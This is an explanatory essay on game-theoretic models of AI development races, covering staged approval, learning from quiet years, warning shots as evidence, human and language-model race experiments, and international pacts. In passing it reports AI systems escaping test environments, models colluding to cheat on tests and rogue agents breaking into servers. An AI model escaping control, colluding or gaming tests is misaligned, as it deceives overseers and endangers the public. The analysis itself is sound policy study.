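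Guerreiro and colleagues expect developers to be more optimistic than the public and to ignore most of the harm to others. Developers therefore release some systems to everyone that should first have a limited trial, and include too many people in the trials they do run. Making them pay for damage afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Taxing the expected damage in advance would require the regulator to know what the developer believes, and developers could pretend to be pessimistic to lower the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. A regulator would first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example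 of a company choosing such a trial voluntarily.

These three papers model a regulator, society as a whole or a single developer, so none of them includes a rival who could get ahead while others wait. Rivalry also weakens the case for learning by use. In the reversible example, rapid adoption is worthwhile only because the planner stops after bad news. A company that expected to continue after bad news, because its competitors would, could not count on that benefit. Full adoption in both periods, whatever the news, would be worth −0.04 × 1.9, or about −0.08.

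### Leaving the risky test to someone else

When several players can learn from each other's experience, each may prefer that another go first. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, model this problem with players who choose between a safe machine with a known running cost and a new one that may be unreliable. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in aircraft. After such batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus learned from Boeing's experience and went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350.

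In the simplest version, a good new machine never breaks down, so a single breakdown, which everyone sees, proves that the machine is bad. Suppose the safe machine costs 2 a year, each breakdown costs 8, a bad machine breaks down once a year on average, and the players discount the future at a rate of 1 a year. If they consider only immediate costs, the new machine is worth using when the chance that it is bad is below 25%. Because they can also learn from using it, it is worth testing at some higher probabilities.

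| Who decides | Full testing up to this chance of a bad machine | Some testing up to |
|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 40% | 40% |
| Two players, each for itself | 33% | 46% |
| Two players together | 50% | 50% |

If there is a 36% chance that the machine is bad, a lone player would test at full scale. Two players who decide separately would each test less than that, because each can learn from the other's tests without risking a breakdown of its own. At 43%, a lone player would not test at all, but each of the two would test a little. If nothing breaks, both become more optimistic and test more, and each then learns from the other's additional tests. Keller and Rady call this the encouragement effect. It does not offset the temptation to leave testing to others, so the two still test less than they would if they shared the costs.

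An AI race differs from Keller and Rady's model in two ways that favor more testing. In the model, a breakdown harms only the player whose machine fails, but a catastrophe from an untested AI system could harm every competitor. A lab that ignores the harm to its rivals may run dangerous tests more often than the labs would if they decided together. The first lab to deploy a new system may also gain customers or a lead, while players in the model gain nothing from being first. Labs are therefore probably most tempted to wait when a test brings no commercial advantage, such as an expensive study of how an AI system could escape control.

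Labs also have some control over what their rivals learn. If a lab hides a failed test, its competitors may repeat the test and face the same danger. If it publishes the result, they get the warning without running the test themselves. In the battery example, fires on passenger jets were hard to hide, but a company can much more easily hide a model's misbehavior on its own premises.

### What quiet years show

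The absence of a disaster is also evidence about the danger, though often weak. Suppose the hazard rate from AI systems is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year. The chance of five years without a disaster is 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, five years without a disaster lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 0.61/(0.61 + 0.95), or about 39%.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that the hazard is 10% a year | Expected hazard |
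|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% a year |
| 5 | 39% | 4.5% a year |
| 10 | 29% | 3.6% a year |
| 20 | 14% | 2.3% a year |
| 30 | 6% | 1.6% a year |

Even this small change can speed up a race. Suppose the hazard comes from systems that two labs already run, and would double if both labs doubled their pace. Each lab wants to go faster only if the extra hazard is below 5% a year. At the start, they expect doubling the pace to add 5.5% a year, so they hold back. After five quiet years, they expect it to add 4.5%, so both speed up. The expected hazard is then 9% a year, up from 5.5% at the start, and if the dangerous case is true, the actual hazard is 20%.

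The labs in this example have reasoned correctly from the evidence, but their race has still become more dangerous. At the start, there is a 78% chance that five years will pass without a disaster, so each lab can expect that restraint will probably end after five years. The threat of future racing therefore weakens somewhat before then, as it does in a race that is likely to finish soon.

People may also lower their estimate of the risk too much after years without a crisis. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a model of how reliance on AI could make an economy fragile, assumes that people estimate the risk of a crisis from how often crises have happened. In each period without a crisis, they lower their estimate by a fixed proportion. If that proportion were 20% a year, five years without a crisis would reduce an estimate of 5.5% to 1.8%, far below the 4.5% that Bayes' rule gives. People in the model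 do not see that the economy is becoming more dependent on AI, so they can grow more confident while the true risk rises.

Looking only at survivors can make a dangerous technology seem safe, because it leaves out the companies that failed. Suppose ten companies each take shortcuts that carry a 10% yearly risk of ruining the company. After five years, about six will still be in business with clean records, and their managers may conclude that the shortcuts were safe. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole industry, any company still operating would find no catastrophes in the industry's record, however high the risk had been.

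A clean record is also weaker evidence about the safety of a system that is more capable than its predecessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. Five years without incidents with one model are evidence about its state hazard, but they are weaker evidence about the step hazard of the next training run, and even weaker if that run is a large jump in capability. Developers can learn more from incidents that stop short of catastrophe than from years without incidents.

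### Pacing when the hazard is unknown

The pacing and stopping games of 2026 leave out this kind of learning because the firms know from the start how large the hazard is at every position in the race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that, in the stopping game, this is the same as assuming that disaster strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. A firm that survives learns that it has not crossed the threshold yet, but surviving does not change the odds it already knew for the next step.

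Other models of AI races also take the danger as given. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, waiting makes AGI safer at a known rate. Gan treats the 75% and 25% chances of catastrophe as separate scenarios. In the 25% scenario, a racing lab would accept a month's delay for a cut of 1.7 points in the total hazard, compared with 8.3 points in the 75% scenario. But Gan assumes that racing labs go equally fast in both, so the comparison cannot show whether labs that initially believed the chance was 75% would speed up after learning it was 25%.

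Keller and Rady model learning about the danger without a race, and Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which firms have nothing to learn about the danger. Combining the two would raise a difficulty for pacing, because firms that stay exactly at the safety threshold run no risk and so learn nothing about the hazard beyond it, however many years pass without a disaster. If one firm began with a much lower estimate of that hazard than the other, time alone would not bring their estimates closer. They would need evidence from laboratory tests, or one of them would have to cross the threshold and expose both to the danger.

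## Warning shots as evidence

If a firm crosses the threshold, the first sign of danger may be an accident short of catastrophe. Such an incident is a warning shot if it changes what competitors believe about the danger. How much it should change their beliefs depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the incident if the technology is dangerous divided by its probability if the technology is fairly safe.

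Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and then an AI system escapes from a test environment. The lab thinks an escape had a 60% chance of happening if the technology is dangerous and a 6% chance if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 10. By Bayes' rule, the lab multiplies its odds of danger by this ratio, which raises them from 1:9 to 10:9, or a probability of about 53%.

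An alarming incident can still be weak evidence. If the lab thought that a safe system would have escaped just as often as an unsafe one, its estimate would stay at 10%. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean.

Containment also weakens the evidence. Suppose half of all escapes would end in catastrophe in the dangerous case, but only 5% in the safe case. An escape that does little harm then has a probability of 30% in the dangerous case and 5.7% in the safe one, a ratio of about 5, so the lab's belief rises only to 37%. People may discount contained incidents more than they should. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says this happens before industrial accidents, when faults appear without immediate disaster and people with an incentive to ignore them do so.

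### From belief to restraint

The two-firm pacing game gives a rough idea of how much evidence it would take to change a race. In the earlier example, pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit. Suppose the firms don't know whether the hazard above the safety threshold is 2% or 20% a year, and initially think there is a 10% chance that it is the higher figure. The table applies the game's formulas to their beliefs after incidents of different strengths.

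| Likelihood ratio of the incident | Belief in the higher hazard | Value of mutual racing, in years of current profit | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 10% | 4.3 | Racing |
| 3 | 25% | 4.03 | Racing |
| 10 | 53% | 3.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 20 | 69% | 3.1 | Pacing |

In the second row, the average hazard is 6.5% a year, which is above the game's lower cutoff of 5%. The firms still prefer racing because they may be in the safe case, where their profits would last much longer. They start to prefer pacing at a belief of about 27%. Between 27% and 59%, each firm wants to pace only if the other will, so the incident makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

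This is only an illustration, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game know the hazard. Firms still learning about it could also, for example, race for a while and slow down after a second incident.

An incident can also come too late. At a belief of 53%, two level firms that had already passed the threshold would pause only if safety research could catch up within about a year. Otherwise they would keep racing, although they would have paced if the same incident had happened at the threshold. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* raises the more extreme possibility that people could pass a point of no return without noticing.

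### Why competitors may race on

Competitors can agree on how strong the evidence from an incident is and still hold very different beliefs afterward if they began with different ones. With a likelihood ratio of 10, one lab's belief would rise from 10% to 53%, while another's would rise from 1% to only 9%. In the example above, the second lab would still prefer racing, which is enough to prevent pacing.

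They may also disagree about the cause. If a government blames an accident on its rival's carelessness, it may conclude that the accident is not evidence about its own systems. Western governments could have drawn this conclusion about Chernobyl in 1986, since their countries did not use that type of reactor for commercial power.

The labs may also think the fault is easy to fix. Suppose they patch it and believe that the patch has cut the higher hazard from 20% to 4% a year. Even at a belief of 53%, racing is again worth about 4.3 years of profit. Whether their confidence is justified depends on how well engineers understand the failure. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, cites the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers could work out exactly what had gone wrong, and six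 of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon did so. The supplement argues that AI developers lack this kind of understanding when a model misbehaves.

Finally, an incident may leave the prize as attractive as before, or make it look larger. An AI system that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it is both dangerous and useful to an army. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expects that impressive military uses of AI would lead governments to invest more. If the same incident convinced both firms in the pacing game that development raises a firm's own profit by 30% a year instead of 20%, they would prefer racing to pacing at a belief of 53%. The launch of Sputnik, which *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites as a shock that changed institutions, made the United States speed up.

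### Could a warning shot speed up the race?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that a warning shot will not slow the race to AGI unless it changes the players' payoffs. He expects it to raise their estimates of D, the loss from a catastrophe. A higher estimate of D does not affect the preference for being first when both states are equally likely to deploy a safe system.

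If a state thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, Tan concludes that a warning shot will make it hurry, because a higher D increases the saviour premium. With no prize for second place, the state prefers to be first if the value of AGI exceeds

(I − D × (π_self − π_rival)) / π_self,

where I is the cost of deployment and the two πs are the chances that its own and its rival's AGI would be safe. The next table shows this threshold for a state with an I of 10.

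| What the state believes | Own AGI is safe | Rival's AGI is safe | D | Prefers to be first if AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 70% | 60% | 40 | 8.6 |
| A catastrophe would be worse | 70% | 60% | 80 | 2.9 |
| It would be worse, and the rival is careless | 70% | 40% | 80 | 0 |
| It would be worse, and both AGIs are less safe | 50% | 40% | 80 | 4 |
| It would be worse, and its own precautions are poor | 50% | 60% | 80 | 36 |

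The second row is Tan's case. The last row shows that his conclusion depends on the state still believing it is safer than its rival. A state whose own system caused the incident might lose that confidence and become more willing to let its rival go first, although governments and companies may be slow to doubt their own safety.

Tan's conclusion also depends on the incident changing beliefs about a catastrophe's severity more than beliefs about its likelihood. If both safety estimates fell by 20 points and D stayed at 40, the threshold would rise from 8.6 to 12, so the state would wait for a larger prize. Many incidents are mainly evidence about likelihood. For example, an escape from a test environment is better evidence of how often safeguards fail than of how much damage a failure could do.

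The argument further assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Tan uses this assumption to explain why he disagrees with Abraham and colleagues, who find that mutual restraint can be stable if AGI is risky enough. He argues that the countries in their model choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game are also already racing. The important question is whether a rival would reciprocate restraint, which remains possible after a race has started.

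Events so far are open to both readings. Roussel and colleagues think state policy depends partly on how harmful losing control of AI is perceived to be. They point to the rise in public concern in 2023, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. Both can be right, since governments can set up institutes to study a danger without slowing development.

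### Private and public incidents

A lab that keeps an incident to itself may become more cautious, but its competitors have no reason to. Even if they have all had similar incidents, secrecy can prevent them from acting on what they learned. In the stag hunt from the first section, a lab should be careful only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will be. Suppose two labs have each had a secret incident that would make them willing to slow down if the other did too. If each sees only a 60% chance that the other has had such an incident, neither slows down.

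If both incidents became public, each lab would know that the other had a reason to slow down, and would know that the other knew the same about it. Game theorists call such information common knowledge. It would give the labs a shared reason to expect restraint and an obvious moment to start slowing down, but it wouldn't force either to do so, because both labs racing is still an equilibrium.

Companies have reasons to avoid publicity about incidents, which can drive away customers or bring in regulators. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a model that helps someone create a pathogen. The company might prefer to conceal its role, or might not have kept the conversations that would reveal it. Companies can also miss incidents. According to the Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), OpenAI's staff took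 weeks to notice that its models were colluding to cheat on tests.

Concealment also makes a lack of reported escapes less informative. In the first example, a period with no reported escapes should lower the lab's belief in danger from 10% to about 4.5% if the lab would have heard of any escape. If companies hid every escape, its belief should stay at 10%.

Even after a public warning, rivals may not trust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which a warning shot convinces the United States and China that AI development is heading for catastrophe. Both would prefer to stop, but each fears that the other will race ahead, so they agree on measures such as limits on the size of new training runs. The warning shot gives them a reason to agree, but each still needs a way to check that the other is complying.

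### After the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a warning to both the United States and the Soviet Union. They came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and each knew that the other had seen the danger. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

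The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had causes besides the Cuban missile crisis. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and fallout from tests in the atmosphere had already alarmed the public. The negotiators therefore had a proposal ready when the crisis gave their leaders a stronger reason to agree. After failing to agree on inspections, they left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and chose a ban that each side could largely check from a distance.

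The arms race continued after the treaty. The United States carried out more nuclear tests than it had before, nearly all underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads to around 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Both governments had become more careful about crises and fallout but kept competing for better weapons. Being careful while still competing may be harder with AI if building a more capable system is itself the dangerous step.

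### The debate over policy

AI safety writers disagree about whether a warning shot would lead governments to act. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) argues for doubt, using the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He argues that this should have been easier than restricting AI, because only a few researchers wanted to do such work, while the economic incentives to develop AI are enormous and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He concludes that anyone who expects governments to respond sensibly to an AI disaster has to explain why good advice would have more influence then than it did after the pandemic.

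In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), the pseudonymous lc prefers a comparison with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. No one could conclusively link a single death to the accident, but according to lc it led to regulations that made new American nuclear plants uneconomic. The public saw the pandemic as a natural disaster, whereas it could blame an industry for a nuclear accident. lc expects that if a large technology company's AI killed millions of people, politicians would compete to punish the company and impose heavy costs on anyone building something similar. lc concedes that much of this response could be counterproductive, and that an AI capable of such a disaster might also be able to kill everyone.

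The two comparisons fit different kinds of race. Strict national rules bind every company in a country, so none has to fear that a domestic competitor will ignore the warning, but they don't bind a rival country. One commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* adds that nuclear regulation largely spared military uses, and that governments might likewise restrict the public's access to AI while laboratories kept working on it. Another doubts that people would agree on the cause. If a nuclear warhead exploded in a city, experts might argue for a year over whether to blame an AI, human hackers or poor security, and by then the public would have lost interest.

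Soares's critics also question how much one example proves. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argues that a government can fail at one problem and still handle a harder one well, so some hope remains, perhaps 10%. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the same post lists threats that did produce a strong response, including the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug. Another commenter suggests that leading labs might slow down without any change in policy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies did pause some training after incidents in 2026.

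Policy on gain-of-function research, Soares's main example, has also changed. In May 2025 a White House executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, condemned the existing oversight of dangerous gain-of-function research as inadequate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace a policy that was due to take effect the next day. Governments can therefore respond to a disaster after a long delay. But this order came five years after the pandemic began, and an AI race may not allow that much time. The order also applied to only one country, far short of the global ban Soares had in mind.

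*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions an incident must meet to prompt an adequate response. It has to happen early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, surprise people, and look like the fault of AI. It also has to turn the public against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. A pandemic that began with AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never establish AI's role, and governments might respond by using more AI to fight disease. The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments should not wait for one.

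Someone can doubt that a warning will be enough and still try to use it. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, Soares told the Associated Press that people should treat the incident as a warning shot against making AI smarter (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). He added that heeding it would probably require global collaboration.

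## Repeated races played by people and language models

The models so far assume that firms and governments work out their best strategies in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models an AI race using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players imitate those who do better. Researchers have since had people and language models play a version of this race.

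### Strategies that spread by imitation

In the model by Han and colleagues, two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In each round, a developer can either play safe, paying for precautions and moving one step, or play unsafe, paying nothing and moving faster, for example 1.5 steps. Each round brings income, with most of it going to the faster developer, and the first to finish wins a prize. Unsafe rounds add to the risk of a setback that wipes out all the developer's gains. A developer that plays unsafe in half of the rounds runs half of the maximum risk.

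Some developers always play safe and some always play unsafe. Others are conditionally safe: they start safe and then copy their rival's last move, as in tit-for-tat. In a simulated population of 100, a developer sometimes compares its payoff with another's, and the higher the other's payoff, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

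In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time two safe ones take, so their prize per round is 1.5 times as large, before allowing for setbacks. The table gives payoffs per round as multiples of what each developer gets when both are safe. A safe developer gets almost nothing against an unsafe one.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Pattern of the game | Strategy that spreads |
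|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | Stag hunt | Safe |

Once the risk exceeds 33%, both developers do better if both play safe. But safe play spreads only if it earns more than unsafe play in a population split evenly between the two, which requires a risk above 78%. In the 70% row, for example, a safe player in such a population averages 0.5 and an unsafe one about 0.68.

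Conditional safety makes little difference in a short race. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind in the first round. It then retaliates by matching the rival's speed but never catches up, so the rival wins the prize. Retaliation also comes too late in other races for a decisive prize.

The 33% figure depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. If developers cared only about the total prize, two unsafe developers would share the same prize as two safe ones, so any risk would make mutual safety better.

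In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. With Han and colleagues' numbers, each developer earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Setbacks reduce the unsafe payoffs, so mutual safety is better when the risk of a setback exceeds 50%. If customers never find out about unsafe play, always-safe developers outcompete unsafe ones only above 64%, but conditionally safe developers do so from 50%. Losing the first round matters little in such a long race, and a conditionally safe developer doesn't let its rival exploit it after that.

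If customers often discover and reject unsafe products, developers can become more cautious than is profitable for them. When unsafe play has a 50% chance of being exposed each round, safe play spreads at any level of risk, even below 33%, where developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore warn that safety rules could do harm in some races and recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long ones.

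That advice depends on whose losses are included. The paper measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when rivals share the setback, but rivals are only part of society. A follow-up paper, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), argues that in a race to lead one field of application, the risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. That claim is more plausible for a faulty medical product than for a system that escapes human control.

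Who competes with whom can also affect which strategy spreads. In the original model, any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players in networks. If each competes only with its four neighbours on a grid, the results hardly change. If a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few, unsafe play becomes less common at almost every combination of speed and risk. The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies.

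### A version for human players

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment based on this model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants acted as rival companies. In each round, each chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, without seeing the other's choice. They then saw both moves and each player's progress, earnings and accumulated risk. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds.

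Each round has the same payoffs as the long race above. The player who is ahead at the end also wins 100 points. If the players tie, each wins 50. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which takes away all of that player's points. The chance of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the maximum chance, which is 10%, 60% or 90%.

Over the whole race, two players who always play safe can each expect 59 points, and two who always play unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping the setback (see the first section). If one player always plays unsafe and the other always plays safe, the unsafe player can expect 121.6 points multiplied by that chance, and the safe player gets 5.4.

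| Maximum risk | Always unsafe against always safe | Both always unsafe | Pattern over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85 | 48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | Stag hunt |

The race is a social dilemma above the 13% threshold from the first section. Between 13% and 52%, always playing unsafe is the better reply whether the rival is always safe or always unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, it is the better reply only if the rival is always unsafe.

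Players can also change their moves during the race, so a rival who always plays safe is easy to exploit. In a nine-round race against such a rival, a player who makes one unsafe move and then plays safe wins by half a step and runs only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

Domingos and Han find that when players can use conditional strategies, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90% risk, conditional safety is the only symmetric equilibrium among their four simple strategies. At 10% and 60%, players in equilibrium play unsafe from the first move on.

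### What the participants did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The share of unsafe moves was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also found no evidence that participants who chose riskier gambles in a separate task played unsafe more often. They added the 10% treatment later, and its higher rate of unsafe play is only just statistically significant. About 69% of the participants in that treatment were South African, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. After adjusting for nationality and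 other characteristics, the researchers found no significant direct effect of the risk level.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Participants who played unsafe in the first round also tended to do so more often later.

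The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. A participant falls a full step behind after two rounds in which only the rival plays unsafe. The estimated increase is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the participant's first move. When the participant had just played unsafe and the rival safe, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of an unsafe move. The effect is hard to isolate partly because unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to play unsafe.

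Domingos and Han describe the findings about the rival's move and race position as exploratory because they were not among the original hypotheses. In the regression they had planned in advance, both effects fall just short of statistical significance. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would have played unsafe without competition.

Even so, the players' responses to rivals fit the idea that people reciprocate. In a repeated game, reciprocity can support restraint, but it can also keep unsafe play going once someone starts it. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always played safe would have earned 59 points each, compared with an expected 7 each if both always played unsafe. Yet more than half of all moves were unsafe, even though each player saw every unsafe move right after the round.

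The evolutionary model predicts this behavior poorly when players usually copy the more successful strategy, giving unsafe play in 99%, 98% and 2% of moves at the three risk levels. To fit the data better, Domingos and Han had to make imitation almost random. A strategy that earns 50 points more than another then has only a 62% chance of being copied when the two are compared. The fitted model can reproduce the small differences between treatments, but mostly by adding noise.

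### Seven language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
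| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 12% to 15% of moves whatever the risk. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, but in 72% of moves at 60% and 54% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. For two identical players choosing between always safe and always unsafe, always unsafe has the higher expected payoff at 10% and always safe has the higher expected payoff at 90%.

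A model can play differently from people even when its average is close to theirs. Pham and colleagues grouped the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns of moves and positions, and found people in all eleven. About 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two patterns that began with both players safe. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

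Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict a player's next move from the risk level, the round, the gap between the players and both players' last moves. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Each model's narrow range of behavior is less surprising given that the study compares many runs of one model with hundreds of different people. A single person playing 60 races might also repeat a few patterns. Because each model played against a copy of itself, it is also hard to tell whether it reciprocates. Claude Opus 5's moves were closely related to its rival's last move, but Pham and colleagues attribute this to both copies responding to the same risk level. Researchers would have to pair the model with a reckless rival to see how it responds to one.

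Pham and colleagues told models to play as executives with different attitudes to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used AI agents to make such decisions could therefore greatly change how they behave by rewording a prompt. The human participants' attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambling task, were almost unrelated to how they played.

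It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. People had to pass a comprehension test before they could play. Pham and colleagues ran their detailed test only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. More capable models may do much better, but sensible-looking moves alone aren't enough to show that.

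Pham and colleagues found that unsafe play did not increase steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16% of moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

### A setback that only the winner can suffer

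In both experiments, a player who finishes behind does not suffer the setback. This matters most at the 90% risk level. Suppose a conditionally safe player meets someone who always plays unsafe. The conditional player falls half a step behind in the first round, plays unsafe from then on and finishes second. It can expect 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points, more than the 7 it could expect by playing unsafe from the start and sharing the prize. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's points, finishing second would be worth only about 1.7.

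In a real AI race, a company that falls behind may have no such protection if a rival's system causes a catastrophe. Participants who cared only about their own earnings also had no reason to worry about harming others. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how players respond to a rival's moves than of how much risk they would impose on everyone else.

The stakes were also small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and participants could earn a bonus of at most £5 across the race and the gambling task. People may gamble more freely with £2 than a board would with its company, although a board may also face much greater pressure to win.

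Participants knew the rules and could see their exact risk on the screen. Any setback came only after the last round, so they had no warning shots and no chance to discover that the technology was more or less dangerous than they had thought. They also saw what their rival did immediately, and had no reputation from earlier races.

The players also could not talk, make binding promises or agree to slow down together. Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments, to test whether these can stop players from responding to an unsafe move with one of their own.

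## Pacts between countries that must hold over time

Unlike the participants in the race experiments, governments can talk and make promises, but no court can force a powerful country to keep them. A pact between rival countries therefore lasts only while each expects to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it.

### Agreeing on terms

Rivals must also choose among many possible pacts. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models this choice as a war of attrition between two states that want different deals but both prefer either deal to none. Once one state gives in, the two play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a grim trigger deters cheating on the deal.

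Suppose that a pact brings benefits of 1 a year in total, and that each of the two possible deals gives one state 0.7 and the other 0.3. Without a deal, each state loses 0.5 a year. A state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other notices. Fearon's formulas then give these results:

| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection lag at which either deal holds | Average time before the states agree |
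|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 7.7 years | 5 years |

The last column applies if neither state gives in immediately. As in other repeated games, the pact can survive slower detection when states are more patient. But a patient state also values the better deal more and loses less by waiting for it. Halving the discount rate doubles both figures.

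By the same reasoning, states should agree sooner on a short pact than on a long one, because whichever state won better terms would benefit from them for less time. A one-year pause in AI development might be easier to negotiate than permanent limits, but the countries would also have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

The result depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon concedes that if states can propose compromises, bargaining theory gives no clear answer. In models that allow compromises, states that know each other's payoffs usually agree at once. If they don't know each other's payoffs, a state may still hold out to prove that it can manage without a deal.

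Fearon applies the theory to the early Cold War. In a 1955 memo, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that the United States was holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded instead that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach, which would make the game a deadlock.

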